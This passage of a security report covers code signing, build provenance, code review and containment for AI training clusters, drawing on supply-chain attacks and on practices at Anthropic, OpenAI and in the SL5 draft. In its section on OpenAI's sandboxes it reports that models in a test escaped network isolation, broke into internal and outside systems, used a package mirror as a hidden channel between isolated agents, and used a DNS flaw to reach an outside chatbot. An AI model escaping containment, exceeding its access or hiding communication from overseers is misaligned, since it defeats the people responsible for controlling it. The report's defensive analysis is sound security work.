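The Shai-Hulud cases above involved outsiders or stolen accounts. The clearest example of an attack by an authorized person comes from XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux distributions. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some machines through their remote login service.

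Jia Tan hid the malicious program in what looked like compressed test data. A script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Jia Tan also signed the archive, so a verifier would have found a valid signature from an expected maintainer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual.

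The XZ Utils project didn't require a second person to approve a maintainer's changes. A reviewer might have questioned the test files, but reading the code wouldn't have revealed what was in them.

### Which defenses would have helped

This table compares the attacks with defenses a lab could require, assuming everyone involved had used them properly:

| Defense | SolarWinds | TanStack | Red Hat | September Actions | XZ Utils |
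|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated builder | No | Yes | No | Protects only the signing identity | No |
| Comparison with an independent build of reviewed source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the second builder doesn't run the Action | Only if it uses the public repository |
| One-week wait for new versions | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two-person review, with `main` required | No | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
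| Log monitoring by the signer | No | Yes, after publication | Yes, after publication | No | No |

SLSA build level 3 requires isolated builds, which would have kept the outsider's files out of TanStack's release builds. Since September, GitHub has let projects limit which workflows and jobs can read or write a cache, according to A'râbi. Isolation wouldn't have helped SolarWinds, where the attackers controlled the build system itself, or Red Hat, where an isolated builder would still have built the attacker's branch.

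TanStack now scans its workflows automatically, but scanning helps only if someone fixes the unsafe workflows it finds. According to Aikido, GitHub had warned the software company PostHog about a workflow vulnerability, but no one acted on the warning before Shai-Hulud attackers exploited the vulnerability.

**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if everyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same bytes. A lab could build the `train` image on two builders run by different administrators and approve it only if the digests match. An attacker who controlled one builder couldn't alter the image without causing a mismatch. Such a comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious file existed only inside the company's build system. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild of TanStack's packages wouldn't have matched the poisoned ones either.

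Comparing builds doesn't help when the source itself is malicious, because both builders compile the same backdoor and their digests match. Two honest builders starting from Jia Tan's xz release archive would have produced the same backdoored library. A build from the public repository would have differed because the repository lacked the script that activated the backdoor, but Jia Tan could have added the script there too.

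Two builders will also produce matching results if they download the same compromised package. And if the second builder takes the commit from the provenance, as it might have in the Red Hat attack, it will rebuild the attacker's branch and confirm the result. To avoid this, the second builder has to choose the commit itself, from the reviewed branch.

Training images are hard to reproduce exactly. Build tools write timestamps and file paths into their output, and compiling a deep learning library can take hours. The thin code layer described earlier is much easier to reproduce because its recipe only copies files. If both builders use the same timestamps and file order, a lab could compare this layer on every build and repeat the slow comparison only when the base image changes.

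A lab that pins its packages can also wait a week before accepting a new version into its internal mirror. People usually found the 2026 npm attacks much sooner than that. Wiz (2026) reports that the malicious versions of the code generator were available for about three hours. TanStack's malicious versions stayed up longer than the project wanted because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that others depend on, but a week's wait would still have been more than enough.

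A one-week wait wouldn't have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the lab needs a way to approve urgent updates early. The malicious Actions were already four months old when they became available again in September, so they would have passed a one-week wait. The lab therefore also needs a list of known bad hashes to block.

A pinned build step can still refer to another step by tag. TanStack's size-measuring workflow called a setup step from a moving branch, and that step called the cache tool by version. The lab would have to pin these inner references too, or copy the steps into its own repository.

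**Two-person review.** The attacker in the Red Hat case avoided review by publishing from a side branch, and the one in the TanStack case changed the build without changing `main`. TanStack's postmortem lists among its weaknesses the lack of a separate approval for each release. A lab could require a second person to approve each signing of an image that can read valuable weights, but the approver might see only an ordinary change, as TanStack's maintainers did. Requiring this for every research build would be too slow.

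The lab can monitor the log by comparing each entry under its own identity with the digests its build service reported from successful builds. SLSA points out that both malicious runs at TanStack had failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. In the Red Hat case, an alert for unfamiliar branches would have revealed the attack.

Both alerts arrive after the signature exists. To act sooner, the lab's verifier could look up the build run named in the provenance and refuse the image if that run had failed or hadn't finished. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't check this. An attacker who didn't break the tests would still pass this check.

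### Are signatures still worth checking?

The usual argument for using signatures despite these attacks is that signatures leave attackers fewer ways in, force them through review or the official builder, and create a record that speeds up the response. The incidents partly support this argument.

Requiring provenance from a project's official build leaves attackers fewer routes. On May 19, 2026, an attacker used one stolen maintainer account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. According to Unit 42, the attacker published them directly, as in the September and November 2025 waves. A stolen publishing token alone doesn't produce provenance from the project's own workflow, so a strict verifier should have refused versions published this way. This works only for projects that normally publish provenance, because otherwise the verifier would also refuse legitimate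 versions.

Getting malicious code through an official build takes more effort, but less than it used to. The worm's source code, including its tools for poisoning caches and stealing tokens, became public on May 12. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) reports that the people behind TeamPCP, the group linked to several waves of attacks, were arrested in Australia in late August. The code generator attack came about a day after the arrests. In October, the worm turned up again in the package described in *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026).

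Signatures alone did not force any of the 2026 attackers to put their changes through review. Signatures can do this only if the verifier accepts only builds from a reviewed branch and the builder actually uses the source it records. Otherwise, an attacker can use the builder to bypass review, so a lab should protect its builder at least as carefully as the cluster.

The records did help investigators. SafeDep traced the Red Hat attack to its cause through the packages' provenance, and TanStack identified the two workflow runs behind its malicious releases. A lab that stores the digest and provenance of every job could quickly list the jobs that used an affected image, if its builds also record their dependencies.

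An unaltered image doesn't prove that the build was safe, because most of this malware steals credentials. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the TanStack packages, brought in the security company Mandiant, which found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. After an infection, a lab would still have to replace every credential that the affected machines could reach.

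Unit 42 warns that the May 11 malware deleted the user's home directory if it found its stolen GitHub token no longer worked. A lab should therefore isolate infected machines before revoking tokens, especially on a Slurm cluster where every node shares the same home directories.

The SolarWinds, TanStack and XZ Utils attacks were discovered because people noticed a break-in, suspicious packages and a slow login, not because a signature check failed. A lab should therefore scan new dependencies for warning signs such as install scripts and sudden growth in file size. It also needs the network and account limits described earlier, because they apply even to jobs whose images pass every check.

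## What do AI labs and security standards ask for?

Anthropic has said that it verifies signatures in its build pipeline, and OpenAI has said that it uses Kubernetes admission policies on its research clusters. Both companies give brief accounts of these practices. The SL5 Standard, a 2026 draft, sets out how a lab should defend against the strongest attackers. Under the draft, GPUs that hold the most valuable weights would refuse any unsigned code.

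### Anthropic's 2025 measures

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It did so as a precaution because it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security protections, which include more than 100 new controls.

Anthropic describes a secure build pipeline with signature verification, based on SLSA. It doesn't give a SLSA level, so it is unclear how hard the provenance would be to forge. It also doesn't say whether a training cluster refuses code that fails the check, or whether the check covers scripts stored outside the image.

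For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed commits and extra reviews of some changes, and it assigns teams to own the critical parts. A signed commit shows who made a change but not who approved it. Anthropic doesn't mention research code here, so these rules may not cover an ordinary training script.

Claude helps Anthropic review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and re-review small updates to changes that people have already approved. SLSA's source level 4 requires a new human approval after every edit, so a repository where Claude alone approved those updates wouldn't qualify. Anthropic describes Claude as adding to its reviews, which doesn't make clear whether a person still approves each update.

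Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which blocks programs that aren't on an approved list. Anthropic describes it as protection for employees' devices, not as a control on training jobs.

An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. These controls cover requests from people, so a cluster needs separate rules for jobs that read weights under a service account.

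ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The researcher who submits the fine-tuning job would count as sophisticated even with no knowledge of hacking. So the insider whom image signing and code review are supposed to stop was outside the scope of ASL-3. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't claim that its measures would be enough.

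Anthropic is more explicit about the partners that host its models. It requires them to have code review by more than one person, integrity verification and protections against insiders. This information dates from May 2025, and Anthropic expected to keep changing its controls.

### OpenAI's admission policies and sandboxes

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, describes research clusters that run Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI uses role-based permissions to limit what each account can do, and it applies admission policies. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, these controls and separated networks are meant to give each workload only the access it needs. That purpose sounds more like checking job specifications than checking image signatures, although an admission policy can do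 either.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI. The security measures it lists include encrypted weights, approval by several people for access to unreleased models, and sandboxes with restricted outbound connections. The list doesn't include signed code, build provenance or admission checks. But OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, and its 2024 account mentioned admission policies, so these omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use such controls.

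OpenAI has said much more publicly about containing code than about approving it, especially since an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The models wrote files to Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Agents that should have been isolated from each other used Artifactory as a message board, and the models also reached the internet through it. Image signatures couldn't have prevented this, because the models acted after their jobs had started. A lab that runs a package mirror, as recommended earlier, should therefore let jobs read from it but not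 write to it, and use a separate machine to fetch new packages from outside.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company had made by August:

- Jobs that run model-written or otherwise untrusted code need stronger sandboxes. So does software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output.
- Breaking into one job or supporting service should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
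- OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

OpenAI reported that these changes were very expensive and delayed its research. In August, it still had many jobs to move to the new environments.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, each job runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a cluster with no internet connection. OpenAI tests this isolation by having its strongest models keep trying to break out.

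If isolation fails, OpenAI can use a central stop system. *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system fails closed, so model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

The 35 seconds don't include the time spent deciding. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the cluster's DNS, the service that looks up network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. Control Room also acts on model output, and halting it wouldn't by itself stop a program that copies weights without running the model.

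### From RAND's security levels to the SL5 Standard

In 2024, the research organization RAND published five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organizations.
5. Those organizations' highest-priority operations.

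*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the fifth level into specific controls. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, produced the standard and wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgments, this doesn't imply endorsement.

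Under the draft, all work on protected models happens on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas of that network with as little software as possible. Training, fine-tuning and any other work that needs direct access to the weights must run inside these enclaves.

The draft then applies CM-7(5), the control on authorized software that NIST relaxes for supercomputers. Inside an enclave, the draft allows only code that the lab has tested and signed, and it forbids notebooks and other interactive coding tools. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can run code that hasn't been through full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. A researcher could test a new training script there on a small model, then submit a signed version to the enclave.

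This division is sensible because it saves the slowest checks for the jobs that could do the most damage. But the draft is vague about what has to happen before someone signs the code. For testing, CM-7(5) refers to another control, whose added guidance is about hardware (counterfeit parts, component origins and physical inspection). Neither control sets a number of reviewers, so a lab might sign code that only its author had read. The draft is probably vague here because this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a lab can introduce code review much faster.

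### Signed code on the accelerator

Most of the checks described so far run on the API server or the node's processor. An attacker with root access to the node can bypass the node's checks and choose what to send to the GPU. Control SI-7(15) is meant to protect the weights even from this attacker. NIST's version of the control has organizations authenticate software before installing it. The version from Thiergart and colleagues would have each accelerator in an enclave verify a signature on all code before running it.

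"All code" includes operators, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. One operator multiplies two matrices, another adds two sets of numbers, and another copies data between parts of memory. A training step runs thousands of operators, and the node's processor normally determines their order and the data they use.

Signing each operator therefore isn't enough. Suppose a copy operator is signed because training needs it. An attacker who controls the node could tell it to copy weights into the area of memory that holds ordinary results, and the GPU would then send them out. Every operator would have a valid signature. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two ways to prevent it:

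- **Approved sequences.** The accelerator's built-in software accepts operators only in an order that the lab has approved. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way. It needs support from the chip's manufacturer.
- **Fused kernels.** The lab combines many operators into one larger program, checks that the program can't leak data, alone or together with others, and signs it. The node can then no longer rearrange the steps inside it. This works without the manufacturer's help but may be more complex for the lab.

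Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either method is feasible for training, fine-tuning, inference or interpretability (research into how a model works internally). Pretraining is probably the easiest of these to fit into an approved sequence, because it repeats nearly the same step for weeks. A lab would still have to either avoid compiling GPU code during the run or put a trusted compiler in the enclave and have its output signed.

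Interpretability is probably the hardest research to do under these restrictions. A researcher might stop a model halfway through a calculation, change a few values and see what happens, then write a different test an hour later. Each test has to run in the enclave because it needs the weights. The researcher can't use a notebook there and may need a new signed operator for every test.

The hardware isn't ready either. According to the draft, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on both the GPU and a protected area of the node's main processor. Manufacturers have to design such features into a chip years before it goes on sale, and the task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

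### How far can outsiders check these statements?

Anthropic and OpenAI each report a SOC 2 Type II audit and an ISO 27001 certification, but neither standard requires training jobs to use signed images. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certification means that a company has a system for managing security risks.

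Anthropic also had an early design of its ASL-3 controls examined by outside auditors, who suggested important improvements. The company listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks. This matters because a signature rule with many exceptions may protect very little. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were.

OpenAI commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year and to publishing significant changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It does this review itself. It says outside assessments, including simulated attacks, also test its security controls, but it doesn't commit to publishing the results.

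After the July incident, OpenAI investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports, according to 日本時事新聞. This suggests that independent investigators can learn a good deal about a lab's research systems, at least after something has gone wrong.

The SL5 draft doesn't solve this problem, because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility meets the physical requirements. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

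Google's published account of Binary Authorization for Borg gives more detail on how code gets permission to run, but it is self-reported and covers the company's internal systems in general.

An auditor could test a lab's claims in this area by submitting the trial Pods described earlier and seeing whether the cluster refuses the bad ones. They could also pick 50 recent jobs that read valuable weights and ask the lab to trace each one to a commit and the people who approved it. Neither test would require access to the weights. The auditor would need to choose the jobs themselves, from the API server's audit log, because a lab that chose them could leave out the ones that ran under an exception.

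## Can code review keep up with researchers who change code hourly?

Google requires reviewed code for production jobs that can read sensitive data, and it enforces this with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), the check on job identities described earlier. Google exempts machine learning code that is still in development. A training cluster runs mostly that kind of code, so an AI lab has to decide which launches to review.

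### How Google ties jobs to reviewed code

The owners of each service write the policy for its identity, and changes to the policy need review too. The default policy, as Google described it in May 2024, has three requirements:

- Google can trace the code to human-readable source, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
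- The job's configuration went through the same process, so no one can change a command-line argument at launch without review.

If a job doesn't meet the policy, Borg withholds its credentials and the job doesn't start. Google describes this as a change from trusting an identity, and everyone who can use it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code.

BAB compares running jobs with the current policies at least once a day. It notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies but leaves the response to them. In an emergency, or if BAB breaks, an engineer can skip the launch check by setting a flag and writing a justification. BAB logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and it alerts both the service's owners and Google's central security team.

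*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week on Borg. Thousands of containers can run the same approved code, so Google doesn't need a separate review for each one. At first Google only monitored violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now usually turns on enforcement for new projects almost immediately. A lab could do the same for each new namespace that can read model weights, even while it is still cleaning up the old ones.

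According to Google's account of BAB, human review before launch doesn't suit some work, notably iterative development of machine learning code and high-frequency data analysis. Google has "alternative controls that compensate for human review" in these cases, but the account doesn't describe them. A lab can therefore copy BAB for its stable services but has to design its own rules for research.

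### How many launches would need a reviewer?

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each launch eight jobs a day. Reviewing all 800 launches at five minutes each would take 67 hours a day, or 3.3 hours per researcher over a five-day week if they shared the work equally. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of Google, found that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on reviews, so the workload looks bearable.

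However, five minutes is optimistic. The median developer in that study reviewed four changes a week, and the median time spent was 2.6 hours, which suggests about 40 minutes per change. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough figure, but it makes a large difference:

| Launches that need review | Reviewer time per day at 5 minutes each | At 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 67 hours | 533 hours |
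| Half | 33 hours | 267 hours |
| A tenth | 6.7 hours | 53 hours |

The wait for approval may be a bigger problem than the reviewers' workload. A researcher who changes the code and launches a new job every hour completes eight cycles in a working day. If each change waits four hours for approval, the researcher completes only two. Working on several experiments at once makes up for some of the delay, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

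Real clusters can be much busier than this example. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 7,200 jobs a day on a Meta cluster with 16,000 GPUs and 4,400 a day on one with 8,000. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) reports over 28,000 jobs in a week on a single ByteDance cluster.

Many of those jobs probably ran code that had run before. A lab should therefore attach each approval to a digest of the code, so that restarting a job or trying eight learning rates needs at most one review. This works only if the settings are plain data and can't name functions to run.

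Large runs need quick approval too. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs started from scratch 26 times in 21 hours, and ten of those starts were for debugging. If each of those ten had waited four hours for a reviewer, the waits would have totaled 40 hours. Each wait would also have wasted about 19,500 GPU-hours, or $58,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, unless another job could use the GPUs.

### Building takes minutes, but signing takes milliseconds

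Automatic steps also add some delay, mostly from building images. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) built images from open-source machine learning projects on a workstation. The median training image was 17 gigabytes and took 14.6 minutes to build. A researcher who waited for a full build before each of eight launches a day would lose almost two hours.

Most of that time is avoidable. In projects with training images, 46% of commits required a rebuild, and 97% of those did so only because they changed files that the build copies into the image. Jebari and colleagues estimate that a typical change of this kind makes the builder repeat about 70% of its work, because the build copies those files before slow steps such as installing packages. The thin code layer described earlier avoids this by adding the code last.

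ByteDance's engineers often install frequently updated packages when a job starts instead of rebuilding the image. This takes 100 to 300 seconds and is the slowest part of starting a job, according to Li and colleagues. Their system, BootSeer, saves the files installed during a job's first run and restores them when the job restarts. Together with faster loading of images and checkpoints, this halved start-up time in tests. A lab's builder could create and sign such a package set for jobs to mount, which would also bring those packages under the signature check.

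Signing itself is fast. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) measured about 42 milliseconds to sign and 45 to verify in its simplest configuration, with Sigstore's services running locally. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Cosign's offline check takes about one millisecond, excluding the program's start-up time. Online checks take longer, roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds per npm package, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

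Checking the job specification is also quick. In *KubeFence* (2025), a policy proxy in front of the Kubernetes API server added 27 to 85 milliseconds per deployment. None of these tests used a busy training cluster, but ByteDance jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically take six or seven minutes to start, so even a full second of delay would hardly matter to them.

### How long do reviewers take?

At Google in 2018, the median code review took less than four hours from start to finish. Small changes typically got a first response in under an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. Earlier studies had found median review times of roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD, on Chrome OS and on three Microsoft projects.

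These figures may not carry over to AI research. Google's median change was only 24 lines long, and the interviews in *Modern Code Review* didn't include research scientists. An early employee interviewed for the paper said that introducing review marked Google's transition from a research codebase, meant for quick prototyping, to a production codebase. A lab that reviews every experiment would be applying a production practice to the kind of work Google did before it introduced review.

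AI-written code has since increased the load. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a person at Meta roughly doubled in length over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases mean about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

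On public projects, reviewers often handle AI-written changes faster, but it is unclear how carefully they read them. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that reviewers handled pull requests (proposed changes) from OpenAI's Codex ten times faster, and questioned how thorough those reviews were. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that projects merged agents' changes faster, but the effect was negligible.

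*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, about the same as for code written by people. But for 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it, which wouldn't meet SLSA's two-person rule.

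### Reviewing every launch

Requiring review for every job is simple to enforce and gives no one a reason to mislabel a sensitive one. Review also catches mistakes, and a failed run on thousands of GPUs wastes far more than the 40 minutes a colleague spends reviewing.

But with hundreds of reviews waiting every day, people would probably start approving changes without reading them. A valid approval would then show only that someone had clicked a button. Researchers would also have a strong incentive to move their experiments into configuration files, notebooks and other places the rule doesn't cover. Reviewing everything makes sense for a small number of stable jobs, but not for all 800 launches.

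### Recording every launch without review

A lab can instead have its builder package, record and sign whatever a researcher submits. The signature then shows only who submitted the code and when. Google allows a similar policy for services without access to sensitive data, under which code may have to be traceable but doesn't have to be reviewed.

This adds seconds to a launch if the builder only copies code into a thin layer. If each of the 800 daily launches adds two megabytes of code, 18 months of records fill less than a terabyte, which is under half the size of the trillion-parameter model from the first section. After an incident, the lab could use the records to find every job that ran a particular file or used a poisoned package. Researchers could also look up exactly which code produced a result.

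A record doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model, though. An insider who expects to be caught may still do it if they plan to leave the country that evening, and an attacker using a stolen account leaves a record in someone else's name. Every job should at least be recorded, but a job that can copy valuable weights needs more than a record.

### Letting unreviewed code run under a weak account

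Much research doesn't need the lab's best model. Researchers can find bugs and compare training methods on small or public models, using an account that can't read anything else. A reviewed base image supplies Python, PyTorch and the launcher, while researchers can change their own code as often as they like.

This protects the weights without anyone having to judge the code, but only while the account's permissions stay narrow. If someone gives the account access to one valuable checkpoint to save a colleague time, every unreviewed job can read that checkpoint. Checking the account's permissions against an approved list every day would catch this, though perhaps not before someone copied the checkpoint.

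The results of these experiments can also contain hostile code, so the lab should pass only plain data, such as safetensors files and JSON, to more trusted jobs.

### Reviewing only jobs that reach weights or the internet

If a tenth of the launches need valuable weights or an outside connection, the lab has to review 80 a day instead of 800. At five minutes each, those reviews would take under seven hours, which one person could almost do in a day. Reviewers could also read more carefully because they would see fewer changes.

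The assumption that only a tenth of launches are sensitive is weak. At a lab whose researchers mostly study its newest model, the share could be half or more. Even at a tenth, reviewing would take 53 hours of work a day if each review took 40 minutes. A lab should measure the share from its storage logs before adopting such a rule.

### Reviewing after the launch

Reviewers could instead read the code the next morning, so researchers never have to wait. Meta reviews some changes after they are merged, and it skips this later review only for changes that meet extra conditions.

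Reviewing code after a job starts doesn't work against theft, because the job could copy the model out of the cluster long before anyone reads the code. It works better against sabotage, because a corrupted model does little harm until someone uses it. The lab could keep a job's checkpoints in storage that no other account can read and release them after a reviewer approves the code. The researcher could continue experimenting in the meantime, as long as the next job is subject to the same restriction.

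### Using AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 800 changes in much less time than people would need. Meta has used one at large scale in a system called RADAR. Adams and colleagues describe how it handles a change:

1. RADAR sorts the change by who or what wrote it, and excludes sensitive areas such as code that affects financial reporting.
2. A machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the 5% with the lowest risk. Some trusted automated tools can submit changes from the safer half.
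3. A language model reads the code. It can accept the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every edit falls into a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code.
4. Automated checks run before RADAR merges the change.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. These rates are weak evidence of the AI reviewer's quality, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble.

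RADAR did save time. Adams and colleagues report that it cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

A research lab could approve few experiments this way. Meta's safe categories mostly cover edits that don't change how a program behaves, whereas an experiment with a new loss function is supposed to change the result. RADAR's risk score predicts production incidents, which are mostly accidents, but an insider could write a small, tidy change that resembles thousands of harmless ones. They could also keep rewriting it until the AI reviewer accepted it. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, it might miss its own mistakes.

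An AI reviewer is more useful if it can block a launch or send it to a person but can't grant access to weights, because it then adds protection without replacing anyone's approval. If it flagged 5% of the 800 launches, people would have 40 to review, which would take a little over three hours at five minutes each. The lab should also limit and report repeated attempts, so that no one can quietly test which version gets through.

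### When the experiment needs the weights

An account with limited access doesn't help a researcher who is fine-tuning the lab's best model or studying how it works internally. The researcher's code changes every hour, and every version needs the weights. The lab can reduce the risk in three ways without reviewing each version first.

A service with a narrow interface can hold the model and perform only a fixed set of operations on it. For the fine-tuning team, it could accept a dataset and a list of settings, train the model, and return scores and sample answers. Two people would review the service's code, which changes rarely, while researchers could change the data and settings all day.

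The interface has to stay narrow. If researchers can send their own Python functions to the service, those functions can read the weights, which is what the service was meant to prevent. Large outputs are risky too. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the service returns 16,000 internal values per layer for each token, at two bytes each. That is 3.2 megabytes per token, so the output for 625,000 tokens would be as large as the two-terabyte model. These values aren't the weights, but no one could tell from the volume alone whether a bug or an attacker had included weights in the output. The service should return summaries where it can. A narrow interface also won't support experiments that its designers didn't think of, which are often the most interesting ones.

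**A limit on outbound data.** Training code usually needs to send out only logs and scores, while checkpoints can stay inside the cluster. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years. An attacker could shorten this to about 500 days by storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16. The limit has to apply to the whole team rather than to each job, because otherwise someone could launch 100 jobs and copy out the compressed model in five days.

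In 2025, Anthropic described preliminary limits of this kind, which it called more experimental than its other controls. It expected them to eventually be strict enough that taking a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult. But some valuable information is much smaller than a full model. A fine-tuned model can sometimes be stored as a set of changes to a public model, which may fit into a day's allowance, and a description of a new training method fits in an email.

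A second person can approve the launch of an experiment without reading all its code. The approver would see who wants to run it, which model it needs, how many GPUs it uses and how much data it may send out. Anthropic already requires a second person to approve an employee's request for access to model weights, and a lab could extend this rule to launching jobs.

Approving every launch would bring back the delays, so each approval should cover several hours. If all 100 researchers needed one five-minute approval a day, the approvals would take about eight hours in total. The approver could notice that a colleague has no reason to use a particular model, and someone with a stolen account would have to fool a second person. But the code can change as soon as the approver has agreed, so preventing theft has to depend mainly on the limit on outbound data.

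### A policy for the fine-tuning team

The fine-tuning team could combine these methods by giving each kind of work its own account. In every case, the builder records and signs the code, an AI reviewer can stop a launch, and jobs have no direct connection to the internet.

| Kind of work | What a researcher can do | What people have to approve | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open experiments, under `finetune-dev` | Run any code on small or public models | Nothing | Theft of the team's code and data; hostile files passed to other jobs |
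| Experiments through a service, under `finetune-service` | Send data and settings to a service that holds the base model | The service's code | Leaks through the answers; training data that sabotages the model |
| Supervised experiments, under `finetune-trial` | Run changing code directly on the base model for up to eight hours | The experiment beforehand, and the code by the next working day | Slow theft within the data limit; sabotage that the later review misses; two people working together |
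| Release runs, under `finetune-runner` | Train a model that the lab plans to use or release | The code and configuration before launch | Harmful code that passes review; a compromised builder or dependency |

The cluster can enforce most of this with the admission rules described earlier. For a supervised experiment, an approval service would record the researcher's name, the permitted model and the end time, and a rule on new Jobs would check that record. Since the API server checks a job only at launch, the approval service also has to stop any job still running at the end time. The experiment's checkpoints would stay in separate storage until a reviewer approved the code. To move an experiment into a release run, the team would submit its code to `main` and train again from a trusted checkpoint, because someone could have altered the weights before the code was approved.

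Suppose 80 of the 800 daily launches need direct access to the base model. Twenty are release runs with new code, and the other 60 belong to 15 supervised experiments. At five minutes per decision, people would spend about three hours a day on approvals before launch and five hours reviewing code afterward. If each code review took 40 minutes, the total would be about 55 hours. The lab could instead have people read only the final version from each supervised experiment and any earlier version the AI reviewer flagged. That would cut the work to roughly 25 hours, plus time for the flagged versions, but an insider could run hostile code midday and remove it before the final version.

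The team also needs an emergency override for when, for example, a release run crashes at night and no reviewer is awake. As at Google, the researcher would give a reason, and the system would save the code and alert the security team. The override should let the fix run without review but keep the limit on outbound data, because the security team might not see the alert until after a model had been stolen. The lab should also hold the checkpoints from that run until someone has reviewed the fix.
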